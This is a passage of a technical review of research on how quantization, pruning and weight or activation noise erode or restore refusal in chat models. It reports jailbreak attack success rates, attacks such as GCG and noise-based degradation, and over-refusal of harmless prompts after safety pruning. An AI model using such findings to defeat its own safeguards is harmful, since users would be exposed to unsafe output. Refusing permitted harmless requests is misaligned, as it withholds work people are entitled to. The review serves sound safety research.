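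loss = KL(p_FT‖p_Q) − α × KL(p_PT‖p_Q)

The first term pulls the quantized model towards the chat model, using only the 500 tokens to which the chat model gives the highest probabilities at each position. The second term pushes the quantized model away from the pre-trained model, using the 500 tokens whose probabilities differ most between the chat and pre-trained models. Within each set, the method rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. α sets the strength of the push, and Wee and colleagues chose 0.75.

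The cleanest test changed only the method's loss. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B, with safety measured on the multiple-choice SafetyBench.

| Version | SafetyBench | MMLU | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit chat model | 62.6 | 68.3 | 7.23 |
| W4A4, squared error | 57.2 | 62.2 | 8.37 |
| W4A4, KL over all tokens | 58.0 | 62.3 | 8.28 |
| W4A4, KL over the top 500 tokens | 57.5 | 62.8 | 8.29 |
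| W4A4, contrastive loss | 60.1 | 62.7 | 8.41 |

The contrastive loss recovered almost half of the safety score still missing with the best ordinary loss, while MMLU hardly changed, so precision can't account for the whole drop. But the gain is probably smaller than it looks, because Wee and colleagues compared several settings on the same model and used the one with the highest SafetyBench score. With α at 0.5 instead of 0.75, for example, the score was 58.1, no better than with an ordinary loss.

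Gains on other models were smaller. Llama-2-7B scored 49.7 with the contrastive loss, compared with 48.9 for standard OSTQuant and 50.0 for the original. Qwen2-7B scored 66.8, 66.5 and 69.4 respectively. SafetyBench has 11,435 questions, so each score has a standard error of about half a point, and both gains could be due to chance. For Llama-2-13B, the original and both quantized versions scored between 55 and 56.

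Better reconstruction helped far more than the new loss did. With plain GPTQ at W4A4, Llama-3.1-8B scored 36.6 on SafetyBench and had a perplexity of 60.8. OSTQuant raised the score to 57.5 using a loss with no safety term. Much of the damage at this precision was thus a general breakdown, which a method can largely repair by minimising an ordinary objective well.

SafetyBench is also a weak measure of refusal. Kharinaev and colleagues found that removing a model's refusal direction left its SafetyBench score unchanged. In Wee and colleagues' results, the pre-trained Llama-3.1-8B scored 69.4 on the questions about offensiveness and the chat model only 56.8, so the test doesn't simply measure the effect of safety training. Wee and colleagues' only direct evidence about refusal comes from Qwen2-7B's responses to harmful AdvBench requests, and they report that the contrastive loss gave the best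 combination of the two results.

It is also unclear how much information about refusal the loss can get from its sample of 128 Wikipedia passages. On such text, the chat and pre-trained models may differ mainly in style, so the loss might preserve the effects of chat training in general and preserve safety as a side effect.

The method adds little computing time if the pre-trained model is available. Quantizing Llama-2-7B took about 26 minutes on one A100 graphics processor, compared with 22 for standard OSTQuant, and the finished model runs no slower. Wee and colleagues have not tested the method on models in which only the weights are quantized, the kind most people run on their own computers.

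### Retraining the quantized model

In *Q-resafe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repaired models after quantization. They first measured the damage in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-Instruct using the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model fulfils. Before quantization, the rates on AdvBench requests were 0.3% for Llama and 9.2% for Gemma.

Three of the four quantization methods in the main comparison also train the model. AQLM adjusts it after compression, LLM-QAT trains it while simulating the rounding, and QLoRA trains small matrices added to the quantized weights. The table shows attack success after training on ordinary conversations, with the repaired models in the last row.

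| Method | Llama-2-7B, 8-bit | Llama-2-7B, 4-bit | Gemma-7B, 8-bit | Gemma-7B, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQLM | 17.1% | 18.5% | 23.7% | 25.3% |
| LLM-QAT | 15.1% | 16.9% | 18.4% | 20.7% |
| QLoRA | 41.7% | 42.3% | 37.1% | 39.4% |
| Q-resafe | 1.6% | 1.8% | 9.8% | 10.1% |

The unrepaired models were almost as unsafe at 8 bits as at 4. If rounding had caused most of the damage, halving the number of bits should have made a larger difference. The training is a more likely cause, but Chen and colleagues did not train a 16-bit model on the same ordinary conversations, which would have separated the two effects.

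The experiments with harmful training data did include a 16-bit control. Attack success rose to between 71% and 85% in the 4-bit Llama models, but the same kind of training also raised it to 50% or 68% in the 16-bit model, depending on the data. Most of the damage therefore came from the data. After the repair, the rate in the 4-bit Llama was about 14%.

To make the repair, Q-resafe gives each prompt x to both the original and the quantized model. It treats the original's reply, y₁, as the better one and the quantized model's reply, y₂, as the worse one. It then trains the quantized model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard method for learning from such pairs:

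loss = −log sigmoid(β × log[π(y₁|x)/π₀(y₁|x)] − β × log[π(y₂|x)/π₀(y₂|x)])

Here π is the model during the repair, π₀ is the quantized model before the repair, and β is a constant. The loss falls when the original model's reply becomes more likely relative to the quantized model's reply. The method doesn't require humans to label the replies.

Q-resafe changes only the weights that it considers important for safety. It scores each weight w by

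importance = average of |w × ∂L/∂w|

where L is the negative log-probability of a reply. This estimates how much L would change if the weight became zero. The method updates the highest-scoring weights and recalculates the scores every 1,000 steps, because the important weights can change during training. It also rounds the updates to the low-bit format.

By default, the method updates 60% of the weights. In 4-bit Llama, attack success was 13.9% after updating the top 20% of weights, 5.5% after the top 40%, 1.8% after the top 60%, and 1.6% after updating every weight.

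Choosing which weights to update mainly saves time. Ordinary DPO on all the weights reduced attack success to 1.5% for LLM-QAT and 2.4% for QLoRA, compared with 1.6% and 2.4% for Q-resafe. It took 9.6 and 3.8 GPU-hours, while Q-resafe took 1.2 in both cases. This suggests that the preference training restores refusal.

The repaired 4-bit Llama performed about as well as the original on tests of general quality. It scored 7.14 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a conversation test graded by GPT-4, compared with 6.65 for the original. On AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to those of an older model, it scored 69.7 and the original 71.4. It took up 3.5 gigabytes, the same as the LLM-QAT model but more than the 2.8 gigabytes for AQLM and QLoRA.

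These results show that a model with 4-bit weights can refuse almost as much as the original did. The repair was less effective at lower precision, with attack success afterwards at 5.9% for 3 bits and 12.4% for 2 bits.

The AWQ experiment, which involves no such training, is weaker evidence. Chen and colleagues report a rise from 0.3% to 42.4% in Llama, but the first figure comes from plain requests and the second from an attack that varies how the program samples tokens. Under that attack, the average rate across six sampling settings was 24.6% for the 16-bit model and 36.4% for 4-bit AWQ, so the like-for-like increase was about 12 points. The repair cut the average rate to 25.0% by leaving the important weights at 16 bits. If it used the default share of 60%, the model averaged 11.2 bits per weight, so the result can't show that a 4-bit model would have kept its refusals.

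### Safety training that tolerates noise

In *Aligned but Fragile*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct further before quantizing them. They used 100 steps of safety training, then ten steps of zeroth-order optimisation, which estimates how to change the weights without calculating gradients directly.

Ordinary training calculates how the loss changes with each weight at the model's current weights θ. The zeroth-order method instead adds random numbers v to the weights, subtracts them, and compares the two losses:

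estimated gradient = [f(θ + βv) − f(θ − βv)] / (2β) × v

Here f is the loss and β sets the size of the disturbance. If the loss is higher after adding βv than after subtracting it, the method moves the weights away from v. Averaged over many random draws, this lowers the smoothed loss, which is the average loss in the neighbourhood of θ:

f_β(θ) = average of f(θ + βv) ≈ f(θ) + ½β² × (sum of the curvatures of f)

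The curvature term favours solutions where the loss rises slowly in every direction. For example, a model with one weight might have two possible solutions, with a loss of 50δ² at distance δ from the first and 0.1 + 0.5δ² at distance δ from the second. Ordinary training favours the first because its loss can reach zero. But with weight noise of standard deviation 0.1, the average losses are 0.5 and 0.105, so the second is better.

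The strength of this preference depends on β. Liu and colleagues used values between 0.0001 and 0.003, and with noise that small, the first solution in the example would still be preferred. The effect could be larger in a real model, where the curvatures of billions of weights add up. The researchers also prove that one suitably small step reduces the average rise in loss under noise. Their proof assumes that ordinary training has already brought the gradient to zero, which 100 steps may not do, and it concerns the training loss, not refusal.

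The last ten steps concentrated on the layers where noise or quantization raised the safety loss most. The table shows attack success on HarmBench requests for Llama-3-8B, as judged by Llama Guard 3. W4A16 means 4-bit weights with 16-bit activations. The noise levels use the paper's own scales.

| Disturbance | Original | After ordinary safety training | After zeroth-order steps |
|---|---|---|---|
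| None | 8.3% | 5.7% | 5.7% |
| W4A16 quantization | 18.3% | 8.3% | 7.3% |
| W4A4 quantization | 37.0% | 25.0% | 17.7% |
| Weight noise, level 2 | 22.3% | 10.7% | 9.7% |
| Activation noise, level 0.10 | 37.3% | 26.0% | 23.7% |

Ordinary safety training produced most of the improvement. W4A16 quantization raised attack success by 10.0 points before this training and by 2.7 points after it. The training may have moved many refusals further from the line between refusing and complying, so that the same rounding error reversed fewer of them.

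The largest gain from the zeroth-order steps was 7.3 points, at W4A4. The percentages are consistent with a test of about 300 prompts. If so, the other gains in the table are well within chance. The results also depend on the scoring method. For W4A16, the zeroth-order steps made no difference when scored with HarmBench's own classifier. For weight noise, they slightly increased attack success when scored by searching for refusal phrases.

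Without layer selection, the ten steps left all three attack-success scores unchanged at this level of weight noise, and perplexity only went from 21.7101 to 21.7099. But in the same experiment, attack success at W4A16 fell from 8.3% to 5.7%, a better result than with layer selection. This inconsistency makes it hard to conclude that the method makes models tolerant of noise in general. The best evidence for the method is that it gave lower average attack success than ten more steps of ordinary training under every disturbance that Liu and colleagues tested.

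The layer tests also cast some doubt on how Q-resafe chooses weights. A weight can matter for producing a safe reply without being especially vulnerable to rounding. When Liu and colleagues selected layers with the same kind of importance score, they got layers 13 to 16, while their sensitivity test gave layers 12, 24, 29 and 31. At W4A4, attack success, as judged by HarmBench's classifier, was 16.7% with the first set and 12.3% with the second.

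The method had less to repair in Qwen2-7B, where W4A16 quantization slightly lowered attack success, from 30.7% to 28.3%. At W4A4, the model's perplexity exceeded 3,000, and its measured attack success was 0% with HarmBench's classifier, 72.3% with Llama Guard, and 100% with the phrase search. Wee and colleagues had kept the same model's perplexity near 8 at W4A4 by transforming the numbers before rounding, which is further evidence that the number of bits doesn't determine the damage.

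For Llama, the zeroth-order steps took 152 seconds, adding 13% to the safety-training time, and used about a third of the peak memory. The preceding safety training slightly lowered average accuracy on 11 tasks, from 67.8% to 66.5%.

### Over-refusal and independent tests

None of the three studies measured over-refusal, though Xu and colleagues did for the key-value cache. Q-resafe's good conversation scores rule out a model that refuses nearly everything, but they don't show whether it refuses harmless questions with alarming wording. Liu and colleagues' training made Llama refuse more harmful requests even without any disturbance, and it may also have made Llama refuse more of these harmless questions.

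The contrastive loss could in principle encourage over-refusal. Suppose a reply can open only with a refusal or an answer, and the chat model refuses 80% of the time and the pre-trained model 40%. With α at 0.25, the loss is lowest when the quantized model refuses 93% of the time. With α at 0.75, the loss keeps falling as the quantized model's refusal rate rises to 100%. Wee and colleagues claim that with α at 1 and no restriction on tokens, the loss is lowest when the quantized model matches the chat model exactly, but this example contradicts that. Their unrestricted version became unstable at that setting, with a perplexity of 69,031. In the actual method, the loss can only affect which rounding errors are made, which should limit any overshoot.

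Other researchers have tested part of Q-resafe. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reimplemented Q-resafe's weight scores on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, keeping the top 60%, 40% or 20% of weights at 16 bits. A competing method of choosing weights preserved performance better, especially when fewer weights stayed at 16 bits. The comparison left out Q-resafe's retraining, which produced its main results. The figures for the contrastive loss and the zeroth-order steps come from the researchers who developed those methods.

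## Pruning and refusal

Pruning changes fewer weights than rounding but changes each one more. In an early experiment, two chat models refused more jailbreak prompts after moderate pruning. In other experiments, removing half the weights made models less trustworthy, but it also made them much less capable. As with rounding error, the effect on refusal seems to depend on both which weights change and how large the change is.

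### How WANDA chooses weights

Much of the evidence comes from WANDA, a pruning method that Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*. The simplest alternative, magnitude pruning, removes the smallest weights. This can go wrong because a small weight that multiplies a large input may affect the output more than a large weight that multiplies a small one. WANDA therefore scores each weight by

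score = |weight| × size of its input

The size of an input is the square root of the sum of its squared values over a sample of text. For each output of a layer, WANDA removes a fixed share of the weights, starting with those that have the lowest scores. Unlike GPTQ, it doesn't adjust the remaining weights to compensate.

In the hypothetical example below, four weights feed one output, and WANDA removes half of them. The last column shows what rounding with a step of 0.1 would do instead.

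| Weight | Size of input | Score | After WANDA | After rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.23 | 10 | 2.30 | 0.23 | 0.2 |
| -0.52 | 1 | 0.52 | 0 | -0.5 |
| 0.11 | 3 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0.64 | 2 | 1.28 | 0.64 | 0.6 |

Magnitude pruning would have removed the weights 0.11 and 0.23, although 0.23 has the highest score. Rounding changes all four weights, but none by more than 0.04.

When Sun and colleagues removed half the weights of the pre-trained Llama-2-7B, its average accuracy on seven tasks fell from 59.7% to 56.2% with WANDA and to 51.1% with magnitude pruning.

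### More refusals after moderate pruning

In *Pruning for Protection*, Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024) tested WANDA pruning on Llama-2-7B-Chat, Vicuna 1.3 and Mistral-7B-Instruct. They wrote 225 harmful tasks, 45 in each of five categories such as cybercrime and hate speech, and put each into ten jailbreak prompts, for 2,250 prompts. The jailbreaks used role-play, distraction or claims of special authority.

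The researchers pruned only the attention layers, to 10%, 20% and 30% sparsity (the share of weights set to zero). These layers hold about a third of Llama-2-7B's weights, so pruning them to 20% sparsity removes about 6% of the whole model. Pruning the other layers, or all layers, improved safety less.

Llama-2 refused more often at 10% and 20% sparsity, but at 30% it refused less often than the unpruned model. Hasan and colleagues report an average improvement of 8.5% across the five categories, but don't specify whether this is in percentage points or relative to the original rate. Vicuna improved moderately, and Mistral hardly changed.

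The paper concludes that pruning helps models that already have good safety training. Llama-2 had the most safety training of the three models, and its refusals increased the most. But the results fit equally well with another explanation, that Mistral's refusals stayed the same because pruning barely disturbed the model. At 30% sparsity, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by only 0.1% in Mistral, compared with 3.8% in Vicuna and 4.6% in Llama-2.

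The table shows other results for Llama-2. The last row gives the number of AdvBench requests that the model did not refuse when the researchers put them into the same jailbreaks.

| Test | Original | 10% sparsity | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 48.3 | 48.1 | 47.5 | 47.0 |
| School mathematics | 19.7 | 17.8 | 18.2 | 15.5 |
| Finding numbers in long documents | 52.2 | 52.6 | 52.0 | 48.7 |
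| Perplexity | 6.94 | 7.02 | 7.16 | 7.26 |
| AdvBench requests not refused, out of 5,720 | 21 | 16 | 14 | 25 |

The AdvBench results follow the same pattern as the main experiment, but the original model already refused 99.6% of these requests, and differences of a few prompts could easily be due to chance.

Hasan and colleagues also tried GCG, an automated attack that searches for text to add to a prompt. It succeeded on 4 of 10 requests against the unpruned model and on none at 30% sparsity. They report this drop as significant (p = 0.03), but Fisher's exact test gives about 0.09, and the attack succeeded on 4 of 10 again at 40% sparsity. This evidence is too weak to show that pruning protects against GCG.

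The rise in refusals on the main dataset is better supported, but the experiment had no control with the same number of weights removed at random. Kaya's later work on rounding shows that one particular change to the weights can shift refusal when other changes of the same size don't, so the result may be specific to the weights that WANDA removed from Llama-2.

### Attention, comprehension and over-refusal

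Hasan and colleagues argue that pruning makes Llama-2 pay less attention to the jailbreak text around a harmful request. They measured how the tokens of the request divide their attention:

attention kept within the request = (attention from request tokens to request tokens) / (all attention from request tokens)

The measure is the share of the request tokens' attention that goes to one another rather than to the jailbreak text, so a split of 30% and 70% would score 0.3. It rose with pruning and peaked at 20% sparsity, where refusals also peaked. Attention in general also became concentrated on fewer tokens.

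The matching peaks are suggestive, but they come from only four versions of one model. The measure covers attention from the request's own tokens, whereas the model determines the opening of its reply at the end of the prompt. Nobody changed the attention pattern directly to see whether refusals changed too.

As further evidence, the researchers found that pruned Llama-2 gave jailbreak prompts a higher perplexity than the original model, even when both gave the plain requests similar perplexities. They see pruning as a form of regularisation, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely, and suggest that it helps the model apply its safety training to unfamiliar prompts.

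Weaker comprehension could also produce more refusals. A model that can no longer follow an elaborate role-play may respond to the harmful request inside it as though someone had asked directly. Severe confusion is unlikely to explain the result at 20% sparsity, because most benchmark scores barely changed. Irrelevant or inadequate attempts also counted as successful jailbreaks, so a model that wrote nonsense would have looked less safe. In one published example, pruned Llama-2 began replying in the character the jailbreak assigned and then refused, so it had understood at least part of the role-play.

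A milder loss of comprehension is still possible, because the benchmarks mostly use short questions and don't test whether a model can follow a long set of unusual instructions. "Paying less attention to the jailbreak text" could itself describe such a loss.

Hasan and colleagues did not test over-refusal, which is the larger gap in the evidence. A model that ignores the story around a harmful request might also ignore context that makes a request harmless, such as a novelist explaining a scene. Kaya found that 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B complied with fewer jailbreaks but refused more harmless requests written in the same style. Without a similar test of pruned Llama-2, we can't tell whether it became better at recognising harm or just more likely to refuse unusual prompts.

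### Removing half the weights

Results are worse for models with half their weights removed. *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong, Duan and colleagues, 2024) pruned three models with 13 billion weights each by removing two weights in every group of four, a pattern that some graphics processors can use to run faster. It compared WANDA, magnitude pruning and SparseGPT, which also adjusts the remaining weights. The tests covered eight areas, including toxicity, privacy, fairness and resistance to misleading prompts.

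Pruning lowered the models' scores by more than 5 points in at least three areas, while 8-bit quantization, which shrinks a model about as much, lowered them by less than 3 points in any area. But pruning also improved Llama-2-13B-Chat's scores in some areas, which Hong and colleagues compare with Hasan's result. Most of the changes differed from model to model.

Compression methods that give the same size on disk can change the weights by different amounts. If the weights follow a bell curve, setting the smallest half to zero causes a typical change of about 27% of a typical weight. Simple rounding in groups of 64 causes a change of about 9% at 4 bits and 0.5% at 8 bits. This comparison can help someone choose how to shrink a model, but it isn't evidence that safety is especially sensitive to pruning.

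*Beyond Perplexity* (Xu, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) tested four pruning methods on Llama-2 and on Tülu-2, which is Llama-2 trained to follow instructions. The methods removed between 10% and 60% of the weights, and at 40% the pruned models began to behave clearly differently from the originals. The table shows results for Tülu-2-7B, with an 8-bit version for comparison.

| Version | MT-Bench, out of 10 | MMLU | Truthfulness |
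|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.93 | 48.8 | 57.7 |
| 8-bit | 5.81 | 46.7 | 57.8 |
| Magnitude, 50% | 2.68 | 31.1 | 30.5 |
| SparseGPT, 50% | 4.12 | 39.6 | 57.5 |
| WANDA, 50% | 3.86 | 36.7 | 41.9 |

WANDA reduced truthfulness by 15.8 points, but it also removed about half of the model's margin above guessing on MMLU. SparseGPT reduced the MMLU score by 9.2 points and left truthfulness almost unchanged. The truthfulness score may be unstable. The table uses a copy of Tülu-2-7B that the researchers trained, and the published model scored only 32.3 on truthfulness before any compression.

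Low toxicity scores were even more misleading. Magnitude pruning brought Llama-2-13B's toxicity score close to zero because the model produced gibberish, which the classifier scored as harmless. With the other three pruning methods, the model's accuracy on questions about social groups fell as sparsity increased, while the bias in its answers stayed about the same or rose.

Neither study measured how often pruned models refuse plainly harmful requests. The two studies show that heavy pruning damages many kinds of behaviour, including some related to safety, but they don't show that it damages refusal more than ability.

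Li, Wang and Duan (2026) ran a more direct test in *Safety-Potential Pruning for Enhancing Safety Prompts Against VLM Jailbreaking Without Retraining*. They pruned models that accept both images and text and gave them a prompt telling them to behave safely. On FigStep, a set of 500 harmful queries, LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B gave safe replies 82.0% of the time before pruning, 89.0% after pruning with WANDA to 20% sparsity, and 57.2% at 50% sparsity. For InstructBLIP-Vicuna-7B, the rate instead fell from 78.0% before pruning to 57.0% at 20% sparsity, then rose to 94.4% at 50%.

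With 500 queries, chance is very unlikely to explain changes this large, so the same method at the same sparsity can have opposite effects on two models. But InstructBLIP's high score at 50% sparsity may be partly an artefact, because the replies were scored by a classifier that could have counted nonsense as safe.

### Pruning with safety in mind

According to *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025), Wei and colleagues found in 2024 that safety behaviour can depend on a small share of a model's weights. A pruning method that ignores safety could therefore remove some of these weights with little visible effect on ordinary tasks. Removing 20% of all weights at random would remove about a fifth of these safety-related weights. WANDA could remove more of them if the inputs to those weights are small in its text sample, or fewer if the inputs are large.

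*Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* tested a pruning method that detects adversarial prompts and responds by protecting the parts of the model involved in refusal. With this method at a pruning ratio of 0.3, Llama-2-7B, Qwen-2.5-14B and Gemma-3-12B refused more WildJailbreak prompts than they did after random pruning or pruning that ignored safety. The improvement was up to 50% for the same amount of computation. The listed measures don't include over-refusal, so some of the extra refusals may have been unwanted.

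Li and colleagues protect weights whose inputs become larger when the model receives a safety prompt. With this method, LLaVA averaged 83.5% safe replies across three tests at 50% sparsity, compared with 70.4% with WANDA. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) instead change the model before it is pruned. In *Addition by Subtraction*, they trained four models so that safety depended less on a few components. This made the models more resistant to attacks that use pruning and reduced the success rate of some attacks by up to 90%.

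In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, Si, Li and colleagues (2026) instead tried to remove the weights that contribute to harmful replies. They collected safe and unsafe replies from the model itself and adapted WANDA's score to find weights that were more active during the unsafe ones. They then ran a search that pruned one component at a time, keeping the versions that still predicted safe replies well but unsafe ones badly. The search stopped after removing about 3% of the weights.

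The table compares each model before and after pruning. Llama Guard 4 labelled the replies to HarmBench requests, and another model graded usefulness on MT-Bench.

| Model | Unsafe replies | Over-refusal | Usefulness, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 22.8% → 1.2% | 22.7% → 46.0% | 8.07 → 7.13 |
| Mistral-Nemo (12B) | 24.2% → 4.3% | 17.7% → 25.3% | 8.78 → 7.67 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.8% → 3.8% | 16.3% → 24.3% | 8.90 → 8.06 |
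| Qwen1.5-7B | 8.0% → 0.7% | 40.2% → 43.0% | 7.40 → 6.97 |
| Gemma-7B | 5.7% → 1.0% | 42.5% → 65.0% | 7.35 → 6.48 |
| Llama-3-8B, further trained | 20.2% → 3.7% | 43.0% → 24.3% | 8.61 → 7.13 |

Unsafe replies became much rarer in every model, and the drop in Mistral-7B was far larger than chance would explain. The success rate of GCG against Mistral-7B also fell, from 53.2% to 17.5%. But usefulness fell in all six models and over-refusal rose in five, so the paper's claim of "minimal utility loss" is too generous. After pruning, Mistral-7B refused nearly half of the harmless prompts that looked adversarial.

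The exception is the Llama-3 model, whose safety behaviour had been weakened by earlier training with a method called SimPO. Its unsafe replies and over-refusal both fell, so in this model at least, the improvement can't have come just from refusing everything more often.

The scoring may exaggerate the fall in unsafe replies. A reply counted as unsafe only if the classifier flagged it and it contained no phrase from a list of refusal phrases. The list included words such as "illegal", so a harmful reply with a warning attached could count as safe.

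Removing the same 3% share of weights from Mistral-7B uniformly and in a single pass worked much worse, leaving 11.2% of replies still unsafe and reducing usefulness to 2.70. Hasan and colleagues removed about twice that share of Llama-2's weights with little effect on most benchmarks. The share of weights removed is therefore a poor predictor of the damage.

Si and colleagues found that Mistral-7B's refusal rate on HarmBench rose from 55.7% to 93.2% after pruning. The pruned model predicted the text of unsafe prompts about as well as the original, which suggests that pruning did not impair its comprehension of them. But it was less likely to generate the first token of a harmful reply and more likely to produce standard refusal phrases.

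To test whether such pruning works only by increasing refusal, *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) removed weights linked to harmful output and then disabled refusal. Llama's chat model still produced less harmful content than before, so the pruning had apparently weakened its ability to produce it. In Mistral's chat model, the reduction did not last once refusal was disabled. This fits the results for Mistral-7B in *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, where fewer unsafe replies came with many more refusals of harmless requests.

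## Random noise in activations and weights, and refusal

Unlike the weight changes made by rounding and pruning, random noise follows no rule, so it can help show whether refusal is fragile in general or only under particular changes. Strong noise makes many models comply with more harmful requests, but it usually makes them less capable too. Weaker noise, including weight noise about as large as 4-bit rounding error, has had little effect on refusal on average.

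### How weight noise differs from activation noise

A layer multiplies its input x by its weights W. If a researcher adds noise E to the weights, the output becomes

(W + E)x = Wx + Ex

If the researcher instead adds noise ε to the activations entering the layer, the output becomes

W(x + ε) = Wx + Wε

The weight noise E stays fixed while the model runs, so the same input x always receives the same disturbance, Ex. The program draws new activation noise ε at each step, so the disturbance changes even when the input repeats.

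Weight noise also changes the outputs for similar inputs in similar ways. If the entries of E are independent with standard deviation s, each output changes by a random amount with standard deviation s‖x‖, where ‖x‖ is the length of the input x. For two inputs x and x′, the correlation between the changes in a given output equals the cosine of the angle between the inputs, whereas with activation noise the correlation is zero.

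One draw of weight noise can push many harmful prompts in the same direction, as rounding error can. Another draw may push them the other way, so the average effect over many draws can be close to zero even if single draws have large effects. Activation noise pushes each prompt separately, so repeated runs over a large set of prompts should give similar refusal rates.

Fresh noise also gives a refusal several chances to fail. If each of the first five tokens had a 5% chance of turning a refusal into compliance, the refusal would fail 23% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵).

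### Harmful replies under activation noise

In *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*, Shahani and Scheutz (2025) added Gaussian noise to every activation layer of ten chat models. They gave the models harmful instructions from Arditi and colleagues' dataset and used Meta's Llama Guard 2 to label the replies. They ran each noise level 12 times with different random numbers.

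For each of the seven models that gave usable results, the table shows the noise level σ (the standard deviation of the noise) that produced the most harmful replies.

| Model | σ | Harmful replies without noise | Harmful replies with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 0.20 | 5% | 31% |
| Gemma 7B | 0.08 | 6% | 26% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 1.0 | 2% | 16% |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.0075 | 2% | 32% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.0095 | 1% | 31% |
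| Qwen2 7B | 0.00325 | 12% | 26% |
| Yi-1.5 6B | 0.009 | 30% | 35% |

The paper reports that noise raised harmful output by "up to 27%". This means percentage points, since the largest rise it highlights is 26.4 points, in Gemma 2B. That model's rate of harmful output rose more than sixfold. The rate rose by about 30 points in both Llama models at their highest noise level, but the paper's comparisons for them use weaker noise.

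Each rise that Shahani and Scheutz tested was statistically significant, but they had partly selected for significance by looking for noise levels that changed the score significantly while the replies stayed readable. Their tests also compare repeated runs on the same prompts, which leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of prompts. The more convincing evidence is that, in five of the seven models, the rate rose at every step from the lowest noise level to the highest.

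At σ = 0.005, Llama-3 gave harmful replies 4.5% of the time, only 2.5 percentage points more than without noise. Increasing the noise by half raised the rate to 32%. The large effects therefore occur in a fairly narrow range of noise levels, just below the point where the model stops writing readable text.

Llama Guard may overcount harmful replies in this range. Shahani and Scheutz warn that it can label incoherent text as harmful, and they checked replies by hand to limit the problem. An experiment by Liu and colleagues shows that the problem can be large. When they raised the activation noise in Llama-3-8B from 0.10 to 0.12 on their own scale, the share of replies that Llama Guard 3 labelled harmful rose from 37.3% to 62.7%. The share that HarmBench's classifier labelled harmful, for the same replies, fell slightly from 25.7% to 23.3%.

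The σ values also don't show which models are more resilient. They differ by a factor of about 300, and the same σ disturbs a model with small activations more than one with large activations. The paper's comparison of resilience across model sizes and families is therefore not very informative. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by scaling the noise to the spread of each model's activations.

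Three models were unsuitable for testing the effect of noise on refusal. Mistral-7B and a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, already complied with about 70% of the harmful instructions without noise. As noise increased, Qwen2.5-7B went from coherent refusals to incoherent or empty output without writing readable harmful replies at any noise level.

Shahani and Scheutz suggest that reinforcement learning made Qwen2.5's refusals more robust, because its developers included harmlessness in the rewards. But this is only one model, and it also had more than twice as much pre-training data as Qwen2. Its refusals are not robust to every kind of change, since Kadadekar found that AWQ and GPTQ builds of the same model refused less than the 8-bit baseline.

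### Deeper training and reasoning

The paper's second finding, that deeper safety training gives no extra protection, comes from an experiment on mathematics rather than safety. Shahani and Scheutz trained versions of the base Gemma 2B on school mathematics problems, varying the number of passes through the data and the number of different problems. Under strong noise, all the versions scored in about the same range. The researchers argue that safety training probably behaves the same way because it also adjusts the weights slightly after pre-training.

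More direct evidence suggests the opposite. When Liu and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B extra safety training, it produced fewer harmful replies under both weight and activation noise.

The third finding, that reasoning stays largely intact, is the main evidence that safety degrades before ability does. Shahani and Scheutz tested the R1-trained Llama five times at each noise level on 15 questions from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult school competition. The model usually still set up its equations and ordered its steps sensibly, and most of its new mistakes were in arithmetic or substitution.

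But it answered far fewer questions correctly. The next table shows its scores alongside the harmful replies of the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B chat model at the same noise levels.

| σ | Harmful replies, Llama-3.1-8B | Correct answers out of 15, R1-trained Llama |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 4.0 |
| 0.007 | 1.8% | 1.8 |
| 0.008 | 8.8% | 0.8 |
| 0.009 | 21.6% | 1.4 |

At σ = 0.007, the chat model's refusals had hardly changed, but the reasoning model had already lost more than half its correct answers. If anything, this suggests that ability declined before refusal, but the comparison is too uneven to establish either order. The two models had different post-training, the mathematics test has only 15 questions, and its answers could run to 16,384 tokens, which gave fresh noise many more chances to cause an error than a short refusal did.

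A fair test would measure reasoning and safety in the same model, with answers of similar length, and score them in the same way. The paper's reasoning score depends partly on whether the structure of a solution survives, but its safety score depends on the final reply. A model whose reasoning looks sound but whose answer is wrong has still lost some ability.

Shahani and Scheutz also noticed that the noisy model seemed to correct itself more often. To check this, they started some answers with partly incorrect working. The model corrected about 83% of the visible errors both without noise and with weak noise, so the noise probably just gave it more errors to correct.

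### The safety basin

Weight noise can leave refusals almost unchanged up to a certain strength and then remove them abruptly. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, call the region where refusals hold a "safety basin". They found one in Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B.

To measure it, they drew a random direction d and changed the weights θ of each layer i to

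θ_i + α × ‖θ_i‖ × d_i/‖d_i‖

Because of the scaling, α = 0.1 means a change a tenth as large as the layer's weights. The researchers moved α from −0.5 to 0.5 in 20 steps and tested each version on the first 80 harmful requests in AdvBench. They searched each reply for refusal phrases and counted it as a successful attack if it had none. Near α = 0, the attack success rate stayed close to the original model's, and further out it rose almost in a single step.

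Peng and colleagues did not define a numerical threshold for the edge of the basin, and they left measuring its width to future work. Steps of about 0.05 would also locate the edge only roughly. They summarised each curve with a score called VISAGE, the average gap between the measured attack success rate and 100% over the tested range, excluding versions that reached 100%. Llama-2-7B scored 85.3. They tried eight random directions for this model and found that the average of three was already close to the final average, so they used three for the other scores.

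At high noise levels, the phrase search could have counted gibberish as compliance. But Peng and colleagues report that the basin also appeared with other measures of harm and other sets of harmful prompts, and that the models' output was still fluent when attack success was high.

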